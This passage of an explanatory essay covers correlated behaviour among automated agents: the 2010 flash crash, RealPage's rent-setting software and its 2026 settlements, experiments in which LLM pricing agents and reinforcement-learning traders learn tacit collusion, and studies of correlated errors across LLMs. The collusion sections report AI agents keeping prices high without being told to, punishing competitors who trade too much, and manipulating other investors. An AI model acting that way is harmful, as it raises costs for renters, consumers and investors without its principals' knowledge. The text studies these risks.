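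Their explanation fits the account-level data well. If arbitrageurs were absorbing most of the selling and then stopped, the selling was left to a group of intermediaries with room for fewer than 6,000 contracts. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, one of the two authors compares a breakdown in arbitrage to the mild first waves of an earthquake, which arrive a few seconds before the destructive ones. One historical case cannot show how often such a warning would be false.

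The market-data firm Nanex argued that the selling program never sent orders that would trade immediately. If so, the program only waited for buyers to accept its prices, and it is harder to blame for pushing the price down. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. The other half were limit orders, which name a minimum price and may have to wait.

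David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara measured what they call order-flow toxicity, the risk to market makers of trading with people who know more than they do, in the hours before the crash. A market maker who keeps buying from better-informed sellers loses money and eventually stops. Toxicity was abnormally high well before the large order arrived at 2:32, which suggests that intermediaries already had reason to be wary. This makes the order one cause among several, which is compatible with the official account, since that also describes a market short of liquidity at the start.

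In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market and contributing to the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them, a practice known as spoofing. Programs that read the order book would register heavy selling interest that did not exist. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea does not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash on 6 May.

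Judging whether Sarao's orders caused the crash requires records of orders that never traded. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* used the whole order book, down to the millisecond. It concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' explanation of a large sale in a fragile market was consistent with the data. Spoofing could still make many programs react to the same false signal, and it would work on any program that assumes all orders in the book are genuine.

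High-frequency trading looks worse in a larger sample of crashes. In *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) studied the shares of 37 large French companies in 2013. They found 148 crashes by searching for moments when a price moved steadily in one direction and unusually fast relative to its normal fluctuations. The average crash lasted nine and a half minutes and lowered the price by 1.35 percent. None was large enough to trigger the exchange's trading halts.

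The French data show what type of trader placed each order and whether the trader was acting as a market maker under an agreement with the exchange. Investment banks with high-frequency operations, trading for themselves, typically started the selling. In the 121 crashes that affected isolated shares, the banks' market makers bought some of what others were selling, though not enough to stop the fall, and lost about €2,800 per crash on average. In the other 27, when many shares fell together, the market makers sold too. Supplying all the liquidity sellers needed would have earned them an estimated €28 or so in an average crash, so leaving was rational even though the exchange paid them fees to stay.

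Bellia and colleagues present this as the opposite of the E-mini result, but some of the disagreement comes from how the studies define a high-frequency trader. Kirilenko and colleagues selected accounts that rarely held large positions. The French regulator classified firms largely by how quickly they cancel orders, so its category includes banks that take sizeable positions. In the French data, specialist high-frequency firms acting as market makers had almost no net inventory at any stage of a crash, much like the 16 accounts in the E-mini. Bellia and colleagues find that these market makers' quotes still contributed to the price falls.

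The finding about simultaneous crashes is the most relevant to lockstep behaviour, but it has the weakest evidence. All 27 of these crashes happened on two days, 14 on 17 April and 13 on 3 September. The paper links the April crashes to a French government budget announcement that morning, but no news was found to explain the September ones. Two days are too few to show what market makers usually do when many shares fall together.

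### How much of the crash was lockstep

The fall in the E-mini began with one very large order from one company, not with many programs selling at once. The programs on the other side were alike in how small a position they would hold. This similarity could arise without their copying one another or their owners buying the same software, because a firm that earns a tiny margin on each of thousands of trades has little reason to keep a large position in a falling market.

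The withdrawals from the stock market were closer to lockstep. Systems at separate firms stopped trading within minutes of each other because the same prices had crossed their thresholds. At first the systems were responding to a common signal, but this became a feedback loop as each departure made the next price drop larger. The evidence comes mainly from what the firms told regulators afterwards, so how closely the thresholds matched is unknown.

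Some herding in the strict sense may also have occurred, among people rather than programs. Staff who kept their systems off because they feared an unknown catastrophe were treating other people's selling as evidence of news, like the second diner, who assumed the first knew something about restaurant A. There was no such news, and the selling came partly from a program following its volume target and partly from firms that had stopped for the same reason as these staff.

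Slower traders did more to limit the falls. In the French crashes that hit many shares at once, the main buyers were investors without high-frequency systems, who bought mostly through orders they had placed long before the price began to drop.

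## One vendor's pricing software used by competing landlords

The trading firms of May 2010 wrote their own stop rules, which happened to be similar. Competing landlords who used RealPage's software had similar pricing rules because much of each rule came from the same company.

### From lease records to a recommended rent

RealPage sold three rent-setting programs: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing explaining the government's settlement with RealPage, AIRM and YieldStar used confidential landlord records on rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' answers to those offers, and occupancy forecasts. The two programs took these records directly from the software landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. Lease Rent Options used figures that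 each landlord typed in, which sometimes included confidential data.

Such records are much more useful than a competitor's advertisements. Anyone can look up the advertised rent of the building across the street, but a landlord normally cannot see that that building's last ten tenants each got a free month, or that forty of its leases expire in May. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, a large apartment manager, describes landlords supplying this kind of information every day.

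AIRM contained three statistical models. One predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment at a particular property. The other two predicted whether a current tenant would renew, one before the landlord had approved a renewal rent and one after. The software combined these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at the property. It also set a target for the number of leases on each floor plan, such as the one-bedroom apartments. A lower target leaves fewer apartments to fill, which supports a higher rent. The software then recommended a rent for the floor plan and a price for each apartment.

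Rules called guardrails could override this calculation. The government alleged that the software used competitors' data to calculate a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation but enforced only the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,500 and the ceiling is $2,000, and the models produce rents of $1,400 in a slow week and $2,100 in a busy one, an average of $1,750. The software raises the first figure to $1,500 and leaves the second alone, so the average recommendation rises to $1,800 even though the forecasts have not changed.

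A new building has no rental history for the models to use, so RealPage substituted records from another property, which it called surrogate data. If RealPage used the same records for two new buildings on the same street, the software would predict that their tenants would react to rent changes in the same way, even if the buildings had different owners.

Landlords did not have to follow the recommendations (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*). They could turn on an auto-accept feature, which put recommended rents into effect without anyone reviewing them. Accounts conflict on how often landlords followed the recommendations. ProPublica's 2022 investigation cited former employees who put acceptance as high as 90 percent, but RealPage has said the rate is much lower. Neither claim separates automatic acceptance from approval by a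 manager, so it is unclear what share of rents the software set with no human decision. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, describes staff reviewing the recommendations daily and using them to set rents.

### Why two landlords might stop undercutting each other

Suppose a small town has two similar apartment buildings, Ash and Birch, with 100 apartments each and different owners. The number of apartments each one rents out depends on both rents:

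apartments rented = 160 − 0.06 × own rent + 0.02 × the other building's rent

If Ash raises its rent by $100, it loses six tenants. Two move to Birch, and the other four leave town or move in with relatives. To keep the arithmetic simple, the buildings have no running costs.

| Monthly rents | Ash's income | Birch's income | Combined income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $2,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $320,000 |
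| Ash $1,700, Birch $2,000 | $166,600 | $148,000 | $314,600 |
| Both $1,700 | $156,400 | $156,400 | $312,800 |

Starting from $2,000, Ash's owner gains $6,600 a month by cutting the rent to $1,700. The cut costs Birch's owner $12,000 a month, but Ash's owner doesn't bear that loss. Birch's owner then does better by cutting too, which brings in $156,400 a month instead of $148,000.

Each owner's best rent, given the other's, is:

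best rent = (160 + 0.02 × the other building's rent) ÷ 0.12

If the owners keep adjusting, both rents settle at $1,600. Each building then has 96 tenants and an income of $153,600. A $1 cut by one owner leads the other to cut by about 17 cents, so the feedback loop has a gain of one-sixth and the adjustments die out quickly.

Now one program sets both rents to maximize the owners' combined income. Because Birch would lose $12,000 and Ash would gain only $6,600, the program leaves both rents at $2,000. Renters pay $400 a month more than they would if the owners set rents independently, and 32 more apartments stand empty. Neither owner has contacted the other, and each might honestly believe the program's recommendations were just good advice.

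A program can have this effect without calculating combined income if it matches any rent cut at the other building within a day. If Birch's owner then cut the rent from $2,000 to $1,700, Birch would probably earn $156,400 a month, less than the $160,000 it already earns. The cut no longer pays because Ash will match it before Birch can win any tenants. Confidential lease data makes matching more reliable because it reveals unadvertised discounts.

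The government's case was closer to this second version. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices. Both used a version of the saying that a rising tide lifts all ships.

Real cities have many landlords, and some of them do not use the software. The North Carolina attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV. Landlords of the other two-thirds can take tenants from those who charge too much, which limits how far a shared program can raise rents. But they may also raise their own rents in response. In the example, an owner who prices alone against a competitor fixed at $2,000 would choose about $1,667 instead of $1,600.

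### Evidence that rents rose

ProPublica reported that prosecutors cited a landlord who told RealPage that it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within 11 months. The example shows what one customer believed, but without a comparison to similar buildings it cannot show whether the software caused the increases, since rents nearby may have been rising quickly anyway.

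*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, compares American apartment buildings that used pricing software with others in the same market. Calder-Wang and Kim collected information by hand on when property managers adopted the software and matched it to rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. During booms, buildings with the software charged more and had more empty apartments than the others. In downturns, they charged less and filled more apartments.

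This pattern could arise simply because the software responds faster to demand. A manager who sets rents once a season will charge too little in a boom and too much in a slump. Software that corrects both mistakes raises rents in booms without any coordination among landlords, and lowers them in slumps.

To separate the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily renters switch between buildings. They used the result to model rents in two cases, one where each company maximized its own profit and one where companies with the same software maximized their joint profit. They tested both models against the data and rejected the first in favour of the second. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in the affected apartments.

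That is far less than the $400 in the example, as one would expect in cities with many competing landlords. The estimate depends on a model of how renters choose, and if the model overstates how easily they switch buildings, it will predict competitive rents that are too low and attribute some ordinary profit to coordination. Companies also chose whether to adopt the software, and those that adopted it may have been better at pricing in other ways.

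In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. It put the average cost to renters in buildings that used pricing algorithms at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023, which implies about 4.5 million apartments. The council drew on Calder-Wang and Kim's work, so its estimate does not independently confirm theirs. The gap between $25 and $70 gives some idea of how much the estimates depend on their assumptions.

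RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, gave a different argument for the company's claim that its use of data had lowered rents. The confidential data included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents. A landlord who would otherwise have copied competitors' advertisements might well charge less after seeing the real figures. This argument does not account for the loss of undercutting, because a landlord can know a competitor's true rent and still have no reason to charge less than that.

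On balance, the research suggests that coordination raised rents modestly on average, on top of any effect from the software responding faster. No trial has tested that conclusion.

### The judgments of 2026

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024 and added six large property managers to the case in January 2025. They brought two claims under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The first was based on each landlord's agreement with RealPage to share confidential information, and the second on its agreement to use software that aligned prices, so the government did not need to show that the landlords had made a deal with one another. The government also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software, because its store of landlords' data made it hard for other vendors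 to compete.

Three of the resulting judgments limit both the live data the software can use to recommend a rent and the data developers can use to train its models.

| Judgment | Live data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Greystar, March 2026 | No confidential data from other property owners | No confidential data from other property owners |
| RealPage, May 2026 | No confidential data from competitors, with two exceptions | At least 12 months old and not from active leases |
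| LivCor and nine states, June 2026 | No confidential data from outside companies, and no pooling between owners | No confidential data from outside companies, and no pooling of rents, discounts or occupancy between owners |

Greystar, the largest landlord in the country, manages more than 820,000 apartments, according to Courthouse News. The US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026), entered on 2 March, also bars it from agreeing with another landlord to use a particular pricing program and from attending RealPage's user meetings. Greystar and LivCor can each avoid the strict rule on training data by using a product that meets the terms of RealPage's own settlement.

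RealPage's terms therefore matter most. The parties filed them in November 2025, and *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that the judge had approved them. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) was less clear, because its summary used the word "preliminary". By 6 July, the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge described the RealPage judgment as "entered" in the case, which suggests that the approval was final.

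As filed, the RealPage settlement treats lease records as inactive once they are 16 months old, when nearly all the leases have ended. It mostly bars RealPage from training models on rents, except for the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. The three existing models may distinguish between states or regions but not between cities, and new models may not use any geographic detail below the national level.

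One exception for live data covers buildings with less than two years of history. Software for these buildings may use records from a building with a different owner, but only if that building is in another metropolitan area, and competing owners in the same area may not use the same records. The other exception lets RealPage continue its limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.

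The guardrails also have to change so that the software can go below the floor by the same percentage as it can go above the ceiling, and the landlord chooses that percentage. Each landlord must set its own conditions for auto-accept, and RealPage may not reward landlords for taking its recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, or as few as four if the government decides it is no longer necessary.

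Greystar and LivCor, like RealPage, settled without admitting wrongdoing. In the Plaintiff States' *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026), LivCor denies the allegations and agrees to pay $7 million, which the text describes as "not a penalty". A judge entered the agreement in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

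Willow Bridge and Pinnacle proposed their own settlements in July and September 2026. After RealPage's federal deal, states continued their case against the company and urged the court to reject its argument that the deal had made the case pointless (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia's separate lawsuit, a judge cancelled a March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

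The settlement with RealPage removes most of the shared confidential data, but competing landlords can still use the same program, and it can still read the rents they advertise. If the program matched every advertised cut within a day, the owners of Ash and Birch would still have little reason to undercut each other. Unadvertised discounts would become worthwhile again, because the program could no longer detect them.

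### When sharing a vendor is lawful

Hotel guests in Las Vegas brought a similar complaint in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*. They argued that competing hotels on the Strip had kept room rates high by licensing pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case.

By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, and argued only that the licences themselves restrained trade. The court disagreed, because each hotel remained free to reject the recommended rates and the guests had not shown that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another. Competitors do not break the law just by independently buying the same product, even if they all raise prices afterwards.

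The decision concerned what section 1 prohibits, which is agreements that restrain competition. It did not settle whether common software raises prices. A shared algorithm can reduce undercutting even when it uses only public data, as the matching example shows, so the economic problem is broader than the one section 1 covers.

New York and California passed laws in October 2025 that reach further. New York's restricts residential landlords' use of software that gathers information from two or more owners and recommends rents or other lease terms, even if that information is public. RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court the following month on free-speech grounds.

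California's law covers prices in every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to bring a case, since plaintiffs' complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Several cities, including Philadelphia and Seattle, have passed ordinances against rent-setting software.

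### Why no crash exposed the problem

In August 2007, funds with similar portfolios lost money together, and any manager who had foreseen the losses would have wanted to exit before the others. Landlords had the opposite incentive if RealPage's software did raise rents, because each landlord using it benefited from the others using it and would have given up revenue by leaving. Competitors who never bought the software could also have gained.

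Renters bore the costs but couldn't see them. A tenant whose rent goes up by $25 a month cannot tell how much of the increase comes from software and how much from higher taxes, new jobs nearby or a housing shortage. A price that stays too high for years also doesn't produce the kind of rebound that showed prices had been wrong in 2007 and 2010.

The matter got wide attention only in 2022, when reporters covered it. The renters' settlement covers leases going back to October 2018, and the period Calder-Wang and Kim studied starts in 2005. The two market episodes, by contrast, were obvious to participants within days or minutes. An operator who watches a fleet of AI agents only for sudden losses would miss a case like this one, because the agents' owners would be making more money than before.

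### Pricing agents that reach high prices separately

Programs from different vendors might also learn to keep prices high without shared data. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competitors avoid undercutting each other, without any agreement, because each expects the others to respond. American antitrust law generally does not prohibit this.

Some evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose when both had adopted the software but not when only one had. The researchers could not observe which product each station used, so some of the pairs may have shared a vendor.

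Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran the first prominent test with LLM agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They used GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. Two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next round. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

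Prices settled well above the competitive level. They were higher when the instructions emphasized long-run profit, and lower when the instructions included one additional sentence saying that undercutting usually increases sales. Agents told to focus on long-run profit wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars. When the researchers inserted a concern about price wars into an agent's notes, the agent chose higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone that the concern affected its decisions.

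Both agents used the same model, so the experiment did not fully remove the common supplier. Two such agents may expect the same response to a price cut because each would respond that way itself. Using models from different companies would only partly solve this, since they also tend to make similar errors.

*LLM Collusion* (2026), by Shengyu Cao and Ming Hu, mathematically analyzes what happens when two sellers take pricing advice from the same model. In their theory, the model starts with some tendency to recommend high prices, and its developer periodically retrains it on the results. If its recommendations vary enough, the sellers end up competing. Once the recommendations are consistent enough, either competition or high prices can persist, and the model's initial tendency determines which. Companies usually have good reasons to want consistent software, so they could cross this threshold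 unintentionally.

Separate experiments suggest that such collusion is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Jussi Keppo, Yuze Li and colleagues found that similar LLM agents priced about 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when the agents placed different weights on future profits, and to 7 percent when they had different data. Adding more competitors also lowered prices, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because the smaller one tended to follow the larger one's lead. Real businesses differ in their goals and data, so results from identical agents probably overstate the risk for an ordinary market. The landlords had lost some of the protection these differences provide, because they pooled their data and used the same software.

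Kushal Agrawal, Verona Teo and colleagues found in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) that LLM sellers in simulated auctions coordinated more when they could message each other, though the strength of the effect differed between models. An antitrust authority could read those messages, but agents that only watch prices may never make an agreement, so they leave little evidence of one.

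### Trading agents that hold back together

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied the same question in a simulated financial market. Their traders were reinforcement learning programs, not language models. Each program tried different actions and came to favour those that had earned the most. Several of these traders had advance information about what an asset was worth, while other participants traded for reasons unrelated to its value.

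Informed traders compete by buying or selling aggressively, which pushes the price toward the asset's true value and uses up the profit. If they all trade less, the price adjusts less and each earns more. The simulated traders learned to do this without communicating. As a result, prices became less informative and the market became less liquid.

The researchers found two ways this could happen. When prices reacted weakly to information and there was little random trading, the programs learned a form of punishment. Each program limited its trading as long as the price looked normal. An unusually large move suggested that one of them had traded too much, and the others then traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable.

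With more random trading, a price move no longer revealed which program had cheated, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. When a program traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck, it gave that action a low score and rarely tried it again, so it never discovered that the action was profitable on average. An action that did well through good luck stayed in use long enough for the program to correct its score. All the programs had this flaw, so they drifted toward the same cautious trading without any threat of punishment. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call the first route artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity.

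The second route is closer to what happened with the landlords, because the similarity comes from the method itself. It also complicates enforcement, because an investigator could examine every program and find no strategy for punishing competitors, even though the traders were earning more than they would under competition.

*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes more recent work by Dou and Goldstein, in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The speculators could profit by starting a price move and letting these investors enlarge it, whereas the AI traders in the earlier simulations made markets less efficient by trading too little.

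## Shared errors that do not average out across AI agents

Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated traders all became too cautious because they shared a flaw in how they learned. LLM agents may share flaws too, since developers train the underlying models on much of the same text with similar methods. If one agent overvalues a share and another undervalues it, their orders cancel and the price hardly moves, but if most of a large fleet overvalues it, their orders add up and raise the price.

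### Why more agents stop helping

Suppose N agents each estimate the value of many shares, and an agent's error is its estimate minus the true value. Each agent's errors average zero across the shares and have variance s² (the average squared error). Any two agents' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they make the same error on every share.

The group's joint error on a share is the average of its agents' errors. To find the variance of that average, add up N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r s², one for each ordered pair of agents, and divide by N²:

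variance of the average = (N s² + N(N − 1) r s²) ÷ N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r s²

The first term shrinks as N grows. The second, r s², is the risk floor, the part of the joint error that stays the same however many agents join the group.

A group of n fully independent agents would have a variance of s²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of agents, meaning how many independent agents would have the same joint error as the correlated group:

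effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) r)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation (r) of 0.48, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 480.52, or about 2.1. For a million agents it would also be about 2.1, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

A market responds to the agents' combined order. If each of 1,000 agents places an order that is typically wrong by $1,000, and the errors are independent, the combined order is typically wrong by about $32,000. If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.48, the combined order is typically wrong by about $693,000.

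A low effective number does little harm if each agent is nearly always right, since the floor depends on s² as well as r. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If every agent values every share 10 percent too high, the group does too, whatever the correlation. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when agents share a model, the average loss in the fleet's worst cases also has a floor that adding agents cannot lower.

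### Seven models in a trading test

The correlation of 0.48 comes from an experiment by Ross and colleagues. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers. They fitted a straight line to show how strongly each model traded to close the gap between price and value. They called the rest of the model's trading non-corrective and calculated how closely this part matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

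More capable models were more alike in their non-corrective trading. Two models' average capability and whether they had the same provider explained 47.5 percent of the variation in correlation between pairs when capability was measured by a rating based on people's votes between chatbots, and 58 percent when it was measured by an exam called MMLU-Pro. The non-corrective part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over a large group reduced this only to 0.010, or about 48 percent of the single-model variance.

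Non-corrective trading is not always a mistake. The fitted line accounted only for the gap, so if two models both bought because analysts liked the share, their shared buying raised the correlation even if the analysts had good reasons. Averaging five answers also removed some of each model's random variation, which made two models look more alike than they would if single orders were compared.

The link between correlation and capability is also less certain than it looks. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects six data points. The models on the paper's list scored between 35 and 88 percent on the exam. A weak model that answers erratically will correlate poorly with every other model, so correlation could rise with capability even if the stronger models shared no particular mistake. Most of the models were small or have since been surpassed.

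Having the same provider made no statistically significant difference, but the test was too small to support Ross and colleagues' conclusion that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, although the panel had seven. Whichever model was missing, only three of the 21 pairs could have had the same provider, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

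### Larger collections of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if each model picked among the three wrong answers at random. On the larger one, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

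Provider did matter on both leaderboards. On the larger one, two models from the same provider chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6 points. The provider effect was 2.2 points on the smaller leaderboard and too uncertain to distinguish from zero in a third test, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. In all three tests, more accurate models made more similar errors, as in the trading experiment.

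Models from different companies are not necessarily different. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, so using both for variety would have added almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen LLM, about 20 percent got none. All the firms were filling the same job, so some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for it, and the 20 percent is not purely error.

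Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a score that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

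If the two models agreed on 91 percent of questions, their score would be 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher scores, especially among models trained to follow instructions.

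Some of this agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions. Most students in a class may miss the hardest exam question without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed leaderboard data with a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. The excess agreement shrank substantially and turned slightly negative for some pairs.

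They also found that this method can hide real similarity. If a group of similar models all miss a question for the same reason, the method treats the question as hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, they could not distinguish the correlation between them from noise, but it reappeared as they added more varied models. They could not determine which explanation was right. Goel and colleagues had made a simpler check and found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, so it remains unsettled how much a question's difficulty matters.

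Agents can fail together because they had similar training or because the cases were hard. The risk floor is the same size either way, but the remedy differs, because a second vendor's model will not help much with a question that nearly every model gets wrong.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the method inflates the models' figure because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent every time would have a correlation of 1. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14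 percentage points on average, a constant bias that the correlation does not measure.

The most recent evidence is *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which collected live daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. They covered 24 large companies, mostly in technology, and the models did not communicate. When all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day, all three calls were "buy" 97 percent of the time in calm markets and 96 percent of the time after the market had fallen. The correctness of their calls had a correlation of 0.96 between models, making the three equivalent to 1.03 independent models. Zhang estimates that the majority call was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for three equally accurate independent models.

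These figures exclude days when any of the three models gave neither a "buy" nor a "sell". More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", and nearly all of those must have fallen on the excluded days, so the 97 percent figure overstates the models' agreement. The data also come from one person's trading system and include only one major sell-off. Still, investors who followed these models separately would have ended up holding many of the same technology shares, the start of a crowded trade.

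### What mixing models can remove

Ross and colleagues divide each agent's non-corrective trading into three parts. The family part comes from the model's design and training, and is shared by agents from the same model family. The common part is shared by all agents because they read the same information or are in the same situation. The individual part is unique to each agent. If the family, common and individual parts make up fractions f, c and e of the variance, with f + c + e = 1, then two agents from the same family have a correlation of f + c, and two agents from different families have a correlation of c.

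If a very large fleet is divided equally among K families, the floor is:

risk floor = (c + f/K) × s²

Mixing model families reduces f but does not change c. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that suggest how much this might help. In the study, four small models chose the true statement from pairs about common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. If the three-part split holds, c is 0.40 and f is 0.28.

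| Model families in a very large fleet | Floor as a fraction of one agent's variance | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Adding a second family gives half of the improvement possible from mixing families. Even agents drawn from an unlimited number of families are equivalent to only 2.5 independent agents.

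Besides shared news, the common part includes anything that models from different developers learned from the same training text, because the split assumes that the family parts are independent. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the main common cause was that all the agents started with the same cash and shares. They reached their limits at about the same time and reacted in similar ways, whichever model they used. An operator could reduce this effect by giving the agents different starting portfolios, without changing the models.

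Whether two models come from the same family is only a rough guide to how similar their errors are. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations of roughly 0.38 to 0.65 between their failures, so some pairs erred much more alike than others.

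Models can also share one kind of error and differ on another. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared product recommendations from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which drew on the same web. The models tended to leave out the same lesser-known brands but favour different ones among those they found. Shopping agents built on the two models would spread their purchases among the brands they found, while a small company missing from the usual websites would lose sales from both groups of agents.

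Two other studies found considerable variety even with identical inputs. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models given the same market data and news made different forecasts, and two members of the Llama 4 family differed more than almost any other pair. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same company earnings calls. Investors and analysts did not disagree more after the calls that divided the models, which suggests that much of the variation came from the models themselves. Neither study shows that the errors were independent, because two forecasts can be far apart and still both be too high.

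### When every agent reads the same thing

Agreement is useful when the information agents share is right. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, LLM traders traded a single stock alongside random traders who ignored its value. The stock's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds, and the LLM traders saw a slightly noisy estimate of it. The researchers tested three models in separate markets and ran each setup five times.

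For all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as LLM traders replaced random ones. When LLMs did all the trading, the average gap between price and true value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller with models that traded more strongly in response to a given mispricing. Sonnet scored highest on general capability but traded the most cautiously.

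The researchers then added eight comments to what every agent read each round. In one version, the comments were ordinary market remarks that pointed in different directions, and the LLM traders still kept the price close to its true value. In the other version, all eight comments were claims that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high.

Suppose the displayed value is $120 and the price is $100. An agent that relies on the display buys. An agent that relies on the comments estimates that the share is worth $92 to $96 and sells. With only LLM traders in the market, tracking error reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. When the comments were ordinary, every order pushed the price toward the true value. When they were false, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet, with Sonnet below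 the 50 percent expected by chance.

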